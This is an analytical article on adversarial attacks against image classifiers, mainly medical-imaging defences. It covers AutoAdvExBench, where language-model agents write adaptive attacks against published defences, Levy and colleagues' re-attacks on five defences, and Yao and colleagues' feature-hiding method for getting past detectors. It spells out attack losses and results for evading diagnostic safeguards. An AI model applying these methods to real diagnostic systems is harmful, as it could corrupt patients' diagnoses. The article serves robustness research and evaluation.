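Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their argument is sound for the fixed tools they had in mind, such as AutoAttack, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to block it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) went a little further by using a program to search for the best combination of attacks, though it still drew on the components of AutoAttack. The argument does not cover a program that reads the code of an unfamiliar defence and writes a new attack for it.

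*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The team included Tramèr, who, like Carlini, was one of the people behind the 2020 claim being tested. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 from a self-study course whose code is deliberately easy to analyse. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs, receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. It works in four stages: get the defended model to run, make it differentiable, try a single FGSM step, and extend that to many steps. A defence counts as broken when its accuracy drops below half of its clean accuracy, a much less demanding threshold than the near-zero results of 2020.

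The version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at the ICML conference in 2025 has these results.

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The claim was already too strong in 2025, at least for machines in general. Agents broke more than a third of the real defences. Between the two individual models, the success rate on real code more than doubled, while the rate on exercises barely changed. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a lower bound for later models.

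In an earlier run by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It managed a useful single step on 13 and a full attack on 11. Much of the trouble was with ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures were ones that human designers also make. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

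Running the agent cost between about 50 cents and 4 dollars per defence, so a designer could reasonably run one before publishing. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the altered images to the defended model, but a failed one is no more informative than any other unsuccessful attack.

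## Re-attacking five published medical defences

In January 2022, Levy and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel posted a preprint describing attacks on five defences that other researchers had designed for medical images. The defences came from CVPR, MICCAI and ISBI, three well-regarded conferences on computer vision and medical imaging. A workshop on health-care security published a later version, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2024), in November 2024, which describes the work as a "qualitative study". In both versions, they advise hospitals to secure their networks and sign images digitally instead of relying on such defences. The numbers below come from the preprint.

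The team built its own copy of each defence and ran the attack that the designers had used, to check that the copy behaved as published. They then wrote an adaptive attack with the same limit on how much any pixel could change. They used standard methods from general computer vision, such as including the defence in the attack's loss function, simplifying the parts of the defence whose gradients were unreliable, and taking many small steps.

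| Defence | Images | Clean | Undefended, original attack | Defended, original attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Gaussian detector (MGM) | Chest X-ray, 14 conditions | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Adversarial training with per-class Gaussians (GMM) | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| The same | Retinal OCT | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Ensemble | Lung nodules on CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
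| Embedded denoiser | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Radial basis function layers (RBF) | Chest X-ray, any condition | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| The same, segmentation | Brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| The same, segmentation | Skin photographs | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The segmentation scores are Dice scores out of 100, and the others are percentage accuracies. OCT (optical coherence tomography) produces cross-sectional images of the retina. The classification scores fall by an average of 50 points between the last two columns. The preprint reports an average fall of 30% for segmentation, but its own figures give an average of 41 points.

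### One Gaussian for all clean images

Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, fitted the Gaussian of their detector to the last hidden layer of a DenseNet-121, a common image network, which they had trained to recognise 14 conditions on chest X-rays. This layer turns an image x into 1,024 numbers, or features, written h(x). Over the clean training images they computed the mean μ of these features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A new image then gets a log-likelihood under the resulting Gaussian, with d = 1,024:

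$$\log p(h(x)) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \frac{1}{2}(h(x)-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu)$$

The detector rejects the image if this value is below a threshold, which Li and Zhu set so that 95% of clean training images pass.

Li and Zhu tested their detector with FGSM, BIM, PGD and a fourth attack that adds momentum to BIM, at a budget of 0.02. They called this a white-box test, but their attacker knew only the classifier and did not try to fool the detector. The detector did worst against FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed attacks and has a maximum of 1, was 0.936 against FGSM and 0.975 against each of the others. Li and Zhu explained that each extra step of an iterative attack pushes the features further from normal. This explanation is sound, and it also suggests that an attacker could add a term to the loss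 to keep the features close to normal.

Levy and colleagues added the detector to the loss alongside the classifier, but found that the Gaussian log-likelihood made the attack numerically unstable. The likely reason is that only the last term of the formula depends on the image, and its slope for each feature is the deviation from the mean divided by the feature's variance across clean images. Suppose feature A has a variance of 1 and feature B has a variance of 0.0001, and an attacked image lies 2 above the mean on A and 0.1 above it on B. The slope is 2 for A and 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000 for B. Nearly all of the gradient then goes into correcting B, and any step big enough to matter for A overshoots on B.

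So they dropped the covariance matrix and used the plain squared distance to the mean:

$$\hat{L} = \|h(x)-\mu\|_2^2$$

The slopes in the example are now 4 for A and 0.2 for B, which a gradient attack can follow without trouble. The attacker raises the classification loss and lowers this distance at the same time, for instance by climbing a combined loss of the form

$$J(x) = L(\theta, x, y) - c\,\|h(x)-\mu\|_2^2$$

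where the constant c sets the balance between the two aims.

The images that came out of this attack also fooled the original detector, covariance matrix and all. This is less surprising than it sounds. Li and Zhu had added a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of Σ to keep the computation stable, so no direction in feature space has a variance below λ. It follows that

$$(h(x)-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu) \le \frac{\|h(x)-\mu\|_2^2}{\lambda}$$

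Pushing the plain distance towards zero therefore pushes the detector's distance towards zero too. The attacker doesn't have to get very close to zero. If the 1,024 features followed a Gaussian, a typical clean image would have a detector distance of about 1,024, and the 95% threshold would be near 1,100. An image exactly on the mean is more "normal" than any real X-ray, but the detector accepts it because it rejects only images whose distance is too large.

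The defended score fell from 90.4% to 4%. Levy's team had set the detector to reject 5% of clean images, so it caught attacked images about as often as it would have by rejecting 5% of images at random.

### One Gaussian for each diagnosis

Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, combined a similar detector with adversarial training. They wanted a defence for hospitals with few labelled images, so they trained on 4,000 labelled retinal scans and another 1,000 whose labels the network predicted. Half the images in every batch were fresh FGSM examples. The detector fits separate Gaussians to the features of clean images in each of four classes (three retinal diseases and normal), so an image's features have to be typical of the class that the network assigns to it.

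The adversarial training used only budgets between 0.001 and 0.003, less than one grey level. Against PGD, the network alone still classified 86.4% of the attacked images correctly at a budget of 0.005, but only 17.5% at 0.01. At the larger budget, the defence relied on the detector, which caught many of the attacked images that the network misclassified when the attacker ignored the detector.

Levy and colleagues could not break this combination the way they had broken the single Gaussian, so they split the attack into two stages. The first lowers the network's confidence in the correct diagnosis until the image drifts into the nearest wrong class. The second raises both the network's and the detector's confidence in that class. For example, a scan with early signs of disease might drift towards "normal", and the second stage would then pull its features into the middle of the Gaussian for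 normal scans. Moving to the nearest class uses less of the perturbation budget, which matters because the network has some real resistance to attack.

On retinal scans the score fell from 52.1% to 14.1%, and on chest X-rays from 45.4% to 19.4%. Levy's team called these scores accuracy, but calculated them by subtracting "adversarial risk", as a percentage, from 100. Li's team had measured this risk by adding up the clean images that the system misclassifies, the clean images that it rejects, and the attacked images that it both accepts and misclassifies, then dividing the sum by the number of test images. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, 5 clean errors, 4 clean rejections and 30 successful attacks give a risk of 39/100, or 0.39. The risk can exceed 1, and it reached 1.057 for one of the networks that Li's team tested.

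They probably counted only attacked images in these scores, because their undefended networks have a risk of exactly 100 on both datasets, even though one of them already had a risk of 20.5 on clean images. If so, 14.1% is the share of attacked scans that the system either rejected or diagnosed correctly, which is a reasonable measure. Under the original definition, errors on clean images would also lower that accuracy.

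That figure is close to the 17.5% that the original network scored with no detector. The budgets probably match, because the copy's risk under the original attack, 47.9, is near the 45.0 that Li and colleagues published for a budget of 0.01. The adaptive attack seems to have removed almost all of the detector's contribution, leaving only the protection from adversarial training, which was small at this budget.

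### Three networks instead of one

Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, trained three networks from different random starting values to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones. Individually, the networks were 75% to 76% accurate on clean images and 39% to 46% accurate under FGSM. They then combined the networks' outputs and added adversarial images to the training set, and accuracy under FGSM rose to 82.3%. They also tried an attack that changes a single pixel, but this was a weak test of the defence because it lowered the undefended networks' accuracy by only about three points.

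Levy and colleagues broke the ensemble without any optimisation across its members. They ran FGSM on each network separately and averaged the results:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_i(x, y))$$

Here L_i is the loss of network i and N is the number of networks. With three networks, a pixel moves by the full ε when all three gradients have the same sign, and by only ε/3 when one differs. Although the attack changes some pixels by less than the ε it is allowed, a single step reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 0%.

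A short calculation shows why averaging costs the attacker so little. Write g₁ for the first network's gradient and s₂ and s₃ for the signs of the other two. To a first approximation, the averaged step raises the first network's loss by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\left(\|g_1\|_1 + g_1 \cdot s_2 + g_1 \cdot s_3\right)$$

where ‖g₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values. If the networks had nothing in common, the last two terms would roughly cancel out, and the attack would keep a third of its force. For the image of 150,528 values used as an example earlier, a third of the force still raises the loss by about 2, enough to cut the probability of the correct diagnosis from 99% to about 14%. And the networks do have a lot in common, because they share an architecture and a training set, so the last two terms usually help the attacker.

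Levy's team concluded that adversarial training offers no guarantee. That is true, but 0% accuracy against FGSM, a one-step attack, points to a more specific fault. A network trained on fresh FGSM images, recomputed as its parameters change, often fails against PGD while still doing well against FGSM. It would be very odd for such a network to get every FGSM image wrong at the perturbation budget used in training.

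The more likely explanation is that nobody recomputed the adversarial images during training. Paul's team describe "adding adversarial images in the training set", and their patent, *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023), describes ordinary training on a set of original and attacked images. Networks trained this way learn to recognise a fixed set of perturbations made to fool an earlier network, but are not trained on perturbations computed against themselves. This would also explain the 80.4%. The original attack presumably used images computed on undefended networks, since the adaptive attack is only FGSM computed on the defended ones. The ensemble's collapse is therefore poor evidence against adversarial training that recomputes the attacks as the network learns.

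Paul's team had used a private selection of CT slices, so Levy's team used a public dataset for their copy. The original networks performed badly on clean images from this dataset, so Levy's team replaced them with ResNet20, a standard network of similar size. Either change could affect how badly FGSM hurts the ensemble, though neither would help a network learn from perturbations it has never seen.

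### A denoiser inside the classifier

A separate denoiser may alter healthy tissue and introduce errors of its own. Xue and Peng, with three co-authors, avoided this in *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) by building the denoiser into the classifier. The early layers of the classifier double as the encoder of an autoencoder. During training the network sees each image in a clean version and in a version with random noise on every pixel, and it minimises

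$$L = L_c + \lambda_n L_n + \lambda_a L_a$$

L_c is the usual classification loss on both the clean and noisy versions of the image. L_n is small when the two versions produce the same high-level features, and L_a is small when the autoencoder can rebuild the clean image from either version. The two constants λ set the relative weights of the three losses. After training, the classifier takes the original image as input, so the image keeps all its detail.

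The defence's weak point is its use of random noise. Xue and Peng chose it over adversarial noise, reasoning that a network that maps many random neighbours of an image to the same features will probably do the same for adversarial neighbours. Goodfellow's linear model gives this little support. With n inputs and weights of equal size m, an adversarial change of ε per input shifts the output by εmn, while random changes of plus or minus ε mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only εm√n. For 150,528 inputs, the adversarial shift is 388 times larger. Real networks are not linear, but the gap is so wide that training on random noise is little evidence of robustness in the worst case.

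Xue and Peng claimed less than the other designers. They evaluated their defence mainly against black-box attacks, which they considered more realistic, so Levy and colleagues did not give their attacker the network's parameters. The attacker trained several substitute networks with the same defence, ran the averaged attack on them, and tried the most effective images on the real target. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 3%.

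Xue and Peng define a black-box attacker as one who sees only the network's outputs, but Levy's attacker also knew the architecture, the defence and the kind of training data. This is still a fair test of security, because a hospital can't count on keeping those details secret when its vendor has published them, but it does not refute the claim as Xue and Peng framed it. It is also unclear how Levy's team picked the most effective images. The 3% is sound if the attacker made several versions of each X-ray and kept the best one, but the true figure is higher if the team dropped X-rays on which the attack had failed against the substitute models.

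The copy of the defence performed poorly even before the adaptive attack. Under the original attack, accuracy was 30.1% for the undefended network and 43.2% for the defended one, both below the 50% expected from random guessing on a two-way diagnosis.

### Radial basis function layers

Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, built each of their radial basis function layers from several units. If f is the vector of features at one point of the image, unit k outputs

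$$\varphi_k = \exp\left(-\beta_k (f-c_k)^T \Psi^{-1} (f-c_k)\right)$$

Training sets the centre c_k, the width β_k and the matrix Ψ, which determines how much each feature counts. A unit outputs 1 when the features match its centre, and the output drops towards 0 as they move away. Far from the centre, a small change in the features barely changes the output, and the designers hoped this would stop a perturbation from growing.

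The same flatness leaves an attacker little gradient to follow. With a single feature and both β and Ψ equal to 1, the slope is −0.78 at a distance of 0.5 from the centre and −0.0007 at a distance of 3, about a thousand times smaller. The designers knew about the risk of gradient masking and ran several standard checks for it on handwritten digits. At the same budget, a gradient-free attack left 70.9% accuracy, while BIM, which has full use of the gradient but ran for only five steps, left 78.9%. They took the first figure as evidence that masking was not the cause of the robustness. The comparison should have worried them, because a working gradient attack should lower accuracy more than a gradient-free one. AutoAttack later reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 0%, as described above.

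Levy and colleagues attacked the medical defences with existing methods. They ran many small steps, tried several attack algorithms on each image and kept the best result. Accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 22.9%, the Dice score on brain tumours to 18.5 and the Dice score on skin lesions to 22.1. At a Dice score of about 20, the network has outlined mostly tissue outside the tumour or missed most of the tumour.

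Their copy of this defence is the least faithful of the five. They could not obtain the original code, the original design did badly on their clean data, and they switched to another standard network, ResNet34. They may also have connected the new units differently. In the 2019 paper, the units take a block's output, and the network passes on both their result and the unchanged output. As the preprint describes it, the copy fed the units the block's input and output together.

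The results under the original attack are also strange. On chest X-rays the undefended copy kept 62.3% and the defended one 50%, so the defence did harm. The 2019 paper reported the opposite on the same collection of X-rays, with 0% undefended and 63% to 65% defended, though its test set had only 200 images. Levy's team suggest that the way the designers attached the units for classification may be the cause, but that is hard to reconcile with the designers' own results, and a mistake in the copy seems at least as likely.

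On skin photographs, the defended network scored 83.3 under the original attack, better than the 77.6 listed for clean images, although an attack should not improve a network's outlines. The clean score may belong to the undefended network, in which case the defended one could be better at the task, but in the 2019 paper the units raised clean scores by at most 1.4 points. Whatever the cause, a score this high means the original attack had little effect, and most of the apparent 61-point fall on this dataset comes from replacing it with an attack that works.

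### How much weight the copies can bear

Levy and colleagues write that their copies of the defences performed much like the originals under the original attacks, and take this as proof that they implemented them correctly. The defended scores agree well for the ensemble and the retinal version of the GMM defence, but inconsistently elsewhere. The first row of this table gives the AUC of the diagnoses, not of the detector.

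| Test under the original attack | Original paper, undefended | Original paper, defended | Copy, undefended | Copy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, AUC | 61.6 | 82.0 | 12.5 | 96.9 |
| Ensemble, accuracy | 39–46 | 82.3 | 0 | 80.4 |
| RBF, chest X-rays, accuracy | 0 | 63–65 | 62.3 | 50 |
| RBF, skin photographs, Dice | 44.0 | 72.5 | 43.9 | 83.3 |

Oddly, the copy of the MGM defence has an AUC of 96.9 under attack, almost ten points higher than on clean images. Li and Zhu had noticed a similar rise, from 81.7 to 82.0, and explained that the detector also rejects a few unusual clean X-rays, which are hard to diagnose. Rejecting 5% of the clean images could plausibly account for a rise of 0.3 points, but is unlikely to account for one of almost ten.

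An altered image that stays within the budget and gets a wrong diagnosis is a successful attack, even if the network is a copy. Whether success against the copy carries over to the original is less certain and varies by defence. The attack on the single Gaussian uses only the detector's own formula, and the team kept the published architecture, so the original would almost certainly fail too. The retinal result for the GMM defence is nearly as convincing. For the RBF layers, success against the copy is weak evidence about the original, and the AutoAttack result on digits is better evidence.

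More seriously, the team never ran the new attacks on undefended networks. In four of the eight tests, the defended network scored lower under the adaptive attack than the undefended network did under the original one. On chest X-rays, for example, the network with RBF layers scored 22.9% and the undefended network 62.3%. The adaptive attack ran for longer and tried more methods, so these lower scores don't show that the defences did harm. The same attack might well have reduced the undefended network to 0%, in which case the RBF layers would have added 22.9 percentage points. The same applies to the 14.1% and 19.4% that remained in the GMM tests. The results therefore show that the five defences fall far short of their published scores, but not whether two of them give any protection. The preprint also omits the budgets, step counts and step sizes of the individual attacks, so another team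 would have to work those out before repeating the study. A longer run might lower the remaining scores further.

Levy's team say all five defences failed because they do not prevent an attacker from using the network's gradient. But their own attack on the denoiser used only the gradients of substitute networks and still reduced accuracy to 3%, so hiding the target network's gradient would not have saved that defence.

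### Replies and later attacks

Designers of general defences replied to Tramèr and colleagues, but there is no record of similar replies in medical imaging. Levy's team wrote to the designers of the RBF layers several times and got no answer, and none of the five teams appears to have published a rebuttal or a repaired version. The University of South Florida applied for a patent on the ensemble in 2020 and received it in September 2023, twenty months after the preprint. The patent is not evidence for or against the ensemble's robustness, because patent offices do not assess whether an invention survives an adaptive attack.

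Later re-attacks on medical defences have mostly targeted detectors. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the clean features at every layer and steers attacked images towards it, which extends the attack on the MGM detector from one layer to the whole network. For medical ensembles, embedded denoisers and RBF layers, the attacks by Levy's team still seem to be the only independent ones on medical images. Researchers continue to propose detectors of the old type. In 2023, Mohandas and Manwani's *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)* proposed another unsupervised detector for medical images based on multivariate Gaussian models.

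## Hiding adversarial images from detectors

Li and Zhu's single-Gaussian detector is one of a family of defences that look for unusual activity inside the classifier. In 2019 these detectors seemed to give medical imaging an advantage over other uses of image classifiers.

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and close-up photographs of moles. Each network chose between two diagnoses. At a budget of 1/255, the BIM, PGD and CW attacks reduced accuracy to below half a percent on all three datasets. The team then trained four detectors on clean and attacked images and tested them on other images. Two, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), calculate a statistic from the classifier's hidden layers. The other two work directly on the features in the last hidden layer. One is a random forest, a large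 set of decision trees that vote. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two groups of points. The SVM received the features in rounded form.

The table gives each detector's lowest AUC against any of the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Random forest on features | 99.97 | 99.97 | 98.7 |
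| SVM on rounded features | 98.9 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| LID | 94.2 | 78.4 | 64.8 |

The 98% AUC applies only to the kernel density and random forest detectors, but those results are very good. On everyday photographs, detectors of this kind often had an AUC below 80% against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues concluded that medical adversarial examples are easier to make and easier to detect than adversarial photographs.

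They explained the second finding by comparing how photographs and medical images activate a deep layer of the network. A small distortion stands out more in a medical image, which activates only a small region of the layer, than in a photograph of a cat, which activates a large part of it. They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. The attack moved the highlighted area from the ear to the face in the cat photograph, and from the lesion to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis in medical images.

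Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The claim that medical images are easier to attack relies partly on photographs needing a perturbation of more than 8/255, but that figure is for targeted attacks. These have to produce one particular answer out of many, whereas a two-class medical network has only one wrong answer. Ma's team also reported that a detector trained on FGSM or PGD recognised every other attack with an AUC of 100%, but they trained and tested it on the same underlying images, changing only the attack.

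None of the four attacks was designed to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that a future attack might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones and fool both the classifier and the detector.

### Why ordinary attacks are easy to detect

Yao and colleagues built such an attack, starting from an analysis of why the ordinary ones stand out. In a two-class network, let z₁, z₂ and so on be the features in the last hidden layer. The network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score for each class:

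$$l_k = \sum_i w_{ik} z_i + b_k$$

Class 0 might be "diseased" and class 1 "healthy". An attacker who wants a diseased retina to pass as healthy lowers the cross-entropy loss J for class 1. The gradient of this loss with respect to a raw score is the class's probability minus its target, which is p₀ − 0 for class 0 and p₁ − 1 for class 1. Each feature affects both scores, so its gradient is the sum of these two numbers, each multiplied by the feature's weight for that class. Because p₀ = 1 − p₁, the sum simplifies to

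$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1})$$

The weights don't change during an attack and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so the gradient for a given feature always has the same sign.

Suppose feature A has weights of 0.1 for diseased and 0.6 for healthy, and feature B has weights of 0.4 and 0.2. When the network gives "healthy" a probability of 5%, the gradients are −0.475 for A and +0.19 for B. At 90%, they are −0.05 and +0.02. The attacker moves against the gradient, so every step pushes A up and B down in a ratio of five to two.

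The gradients in this example shrink as the network becomes more confident, but multiplying the whole gradient by a smaller positive number does not change the sign at any pixel. BIM and PGD use only these signs, so they keep taking full-sized steps long after the diagnosis has changed. This also explains why Ma's detectors, like Li and Zhu's, did worst against the one-step FGSM.

Overshooting is only part of the explanation. Yao's team set their CW attack to target the average gap between raw scores, so the classifier should have labelled its images with roughly ordinary confidence. On retinal images, five of their six detectors still had an AUC of at least 98.8%. The attack presumably reached an ordinary score through an unusual combination of features.

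The proof covers the gradient with respect to the features, but an attacker can change only pixels, and each pixel affects many features. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured how attacks changed the features. Features with a larger weight difference tended to change more, and different attacks moved them in similar directions.

With more than two classes, the result holds for only some of the features. If the attacker's target is class c, the gradient becomes

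$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(w_{ik}-w_{ic})$$

If a feature's weight is larger for the target class than for any other, every term in the gradient is negative and the attack always pushes that feature up. For other features, the direction can depend on the current probabilities. For example, with a target weight of 0.2 and other weights of 0.6 and −0.3, the gradient is 0.4p₁ − 0.5p₂, which can have either sign. According to *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, the extended 2023 version of the work, the features that always rise are enough to make an image unusual.

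### How far the features can move

This argument applies equally to ordinary photographs, so it does not explain why adversarial medical images are easier to detect. To find out why, Yao and colleagues ran a stress test in which they ignored the diagnosis and used BIM to raise or lower the average activity in one layer as far as possible, with a budget of 1/256. They compared a network for retinal images with one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. These are the results of raising the activity.

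| Layer of ResNet-50 | Retina, before and after | Increase | CIFAR-10, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.048 → 0.084 | 1.8 times | 0.037 → 0.043 | 1.2 times |
| 45 | 0.191 → 0.731 | 3.8 times | 0.166 → 0.203 | 1.2 times |
| 48 | 0.375 → 2.048 | 5.5 times | 0.190 → 0.264 | 1.4 times |

When they lowered the activity instead, layer 48 lost 74% on retinal images and 22% on CIFAR-10.

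Image size may account for part of this difference. The retinal images had 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. In Goodfellow's linear model, the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of inputs. The extended paper added chest X-rays and ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. It still found that the features of medical images moved more, so size is probably not the only cause.

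But larger images do seem easier to attack. In another experiment, Yao's team attacked three-dimensional brain CT scans, each with about 2.2 million values, using perturbation budgets as small as 0.01/256. The attack succeeded more often on these scans than on two-dimensional images, and halving the scans' resolution in all three dimensions made the network much harder to fool.

The stress test changes how Ma's results should be read. A medical image's features are easy to move, so an attacker who ignores them pushes them far outside the normal range, but one who takes them into account can use the same weakness to keep them within it.

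### The hierarchical feature constraint

Earlier attacks tried to hide adversarial images from detectors by changing an image's pixels until its features matched those of a "guide image", a real image of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. This is difficult with medical images because two patients' scans differ in background and anatomy, and a tiny perturbation cannot make their features match in every layer.

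Yao's method, the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC), only requires the features to be typical of the target class. Before the attack, the attacker runs clean images of that class through the network and averages each channel's activity in each layer. The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture to each layer's averages, describing them as several clusters, each with its own mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

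At each step of the attack, the attacker finds the cluster under which the image is most likely in every layer and adds up the distances to these clusters:

$$J_{HFC} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,(f_l(x)-\mu_l)^T\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(f_l(x)-\mu_l)$$

Here f_l(x) contains the channel averages in layer l, and μ_l and Σ_l are the mean and covariance of the chosen cluster. The weight λ_l is one divided by the number of channels, so that wide layers do not dominate. The attacker adds J_HFC to the usual classification loss and runs BIM, PGD or CW as before to lower the sum.

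A mixture of Gaussians can fit clean data more closely than a single Gaussian. Suppose a feature is close to 2 in half of the healthy retinas and close to 8 in the other half. A single Gaussian would have its mean at 5, so an attacker using it would move the feature to a value that no healthy retina has. A mixture with two clusters would move it to 2 or 8. In practice, adding clusters made little difference. On retinal images, the average AUC of the six detectors was 55.4% when the attacker used one cluster per layer and 50.4% with 64.

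The attacker in these experiments knows the classifier and its parameters but not which detector the hospital uses. This attacker is weaker than the white-box attacker in Levy's study, who could include the detector in the loss. A single HFC attack has to work against every detector, and an attacker who knew the detector could probably do better.

### The six detectors

Yao and colleagues tested HFC against six detectors that other researchers had designed for ordinary photographs.

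**Kernel density** measures how closely clean training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer. Nearby training images add a lot to the score, and distant ones add almost nothing. The detector flags images with a low score.

The **Mahalanobis distance** detector uses the same measure as Li and Zhu, which is the distance from the mean of the clean features, allowing for their covariance. It computes this distance in every layer and combines the results.

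**LID** compares the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours among clean images. If r₁ to rₙ are these distances in increasing order,

$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

An image inside a cluster of clean images might have neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a LID of 1.7. An image some way outside the cluster is about equally far from all its neighbours. Distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give a LID of 12.5, so a high value is suspicious.

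The SVM learns a boundary between clean and attacked images from their features in the last hidden layer. The neural-network detector does much the same, but uses a separate small network for each layer and adds up the networks' scores.

The Bayesian uncertainty detector runs the model on an image 50 times, each time switching off a random 30% of the last hidden layer's features, and measures how much the predictions vary. It is a version of the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

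The SVM and the neural network learn from examples of ordinary attacks. The Mahalanobis and LID detectors also use such examples, to set each layer's weight.

### Results with a budget of one grey level

The team used public collections of 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays. After training the classifiers and detectors, they had about 220 retinal images and 320 X-rays left for the final test. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the detector's performance against ordinary PGD, then against PGD with HFC, both at a budget of 1/256.

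| Detector | Retina, AUC | Retina, TPR@90 | X-ray, AUC | X-ray, TPR@90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 | 98.6 → 13.2 | 100 → 82.3 | 100 → 50.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 → 4.2 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| LID | 99.6 → 73.2 | 98.6 → 35.5 | 100 → 49.1 | 100 → 1.5 |
| SVM | 99.8 → 23.1 | 99.5 → 0 | 100 → 5.8 | 100 → 0 |
| Neural network | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 8.2 | 100 → 33.7 | 100 → 0 |
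| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9 → 35.9 | 9.1 → 0 | 49.2 → 26.2 | 22.7 → 0 |

With HFC, PGD still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the retinal images and 90.9% of the X-rays. About 86% of all attempts on retinal images both changed the diagnosis and got past the kernel density detector. On X-rays, about 45% did, because the detector still caught half of the attacked images. Yao's team tested each detector separately, though a hospital could run several at once.

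Bayesian uncertainty was already poor at detecting ordinary PGD attacks, because PGD makes the network so confident that switching off some features hardly changes the prediction. It did better against CW, with an AUC of 93.0% on retinal images and 98.3% on X-rays.

HFC also worked on a dataset of 1,486 CT scans of brain haemorrhages with four possible causes. It changed the diagnosis every time, and the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 100% to 0%. The SVM did better than on the other datasets, detecting 51.5% of the scans attacked with PGD. This test had only about 74 scans, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

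For comparison, the extended paper applied HFC to CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/256. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell only from 91.4% to 82.7%, and the neural network's from 99.8% to 87.3%. On chest X-rays, a budget of 1/256 reduced the AUCs to 0% and about 32%, respectively. This supports the idea that the easily moved features of medical images make ordinary attacks easy to detect and also make it easier to hide attacks from detectors.

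Keeping the network's parameters secret, so that the attacker knew only its architecture, made hiding less reliable but did not always prevent it. Yao's team trained substitute networks and detectors on the same data as the target's, raised the perturbation budget to 4/256, and transferred the resulting images to the target. On retinal images with ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 9.1%, but the attack changed only 68.2% of the diagnoses. On X-rays with the same architecture, the AUC was 85.9% for Mahalanobis and 89.4% for kernel density. With VGG-16, their AUCs on X-rays were only 8.6% and 34.6%.

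These results do not include APGD, the strongest version of PGD, which is part of AutoAttack and adjusts its own step size. The method does not combine directly with APGD because the extra term disrupts the step-size adjustment. A version that solved this problem might lower the detection rates further.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

Yao and colleagues also compared HFC with four older ways of evading detectors. Two used guide images, chosen at random or for their similarity to the original. The other two added a detector's formula for kernel density or LID to the loss. These are the detectors' AUCs on chest X-rays and the share of diagnoses each attack changed.

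| Attack | Diagnoses changed | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis | Neural network | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guide | 94.8% | 77.0 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 79.3 | 13.0 |
| Closest guide | 53.1% | 80.1 | 71.3 | 38.3 | 87.7 | 9.0 |
| Kernel density in the loss | 100% | 58.2 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 95.6 | 15.3 |
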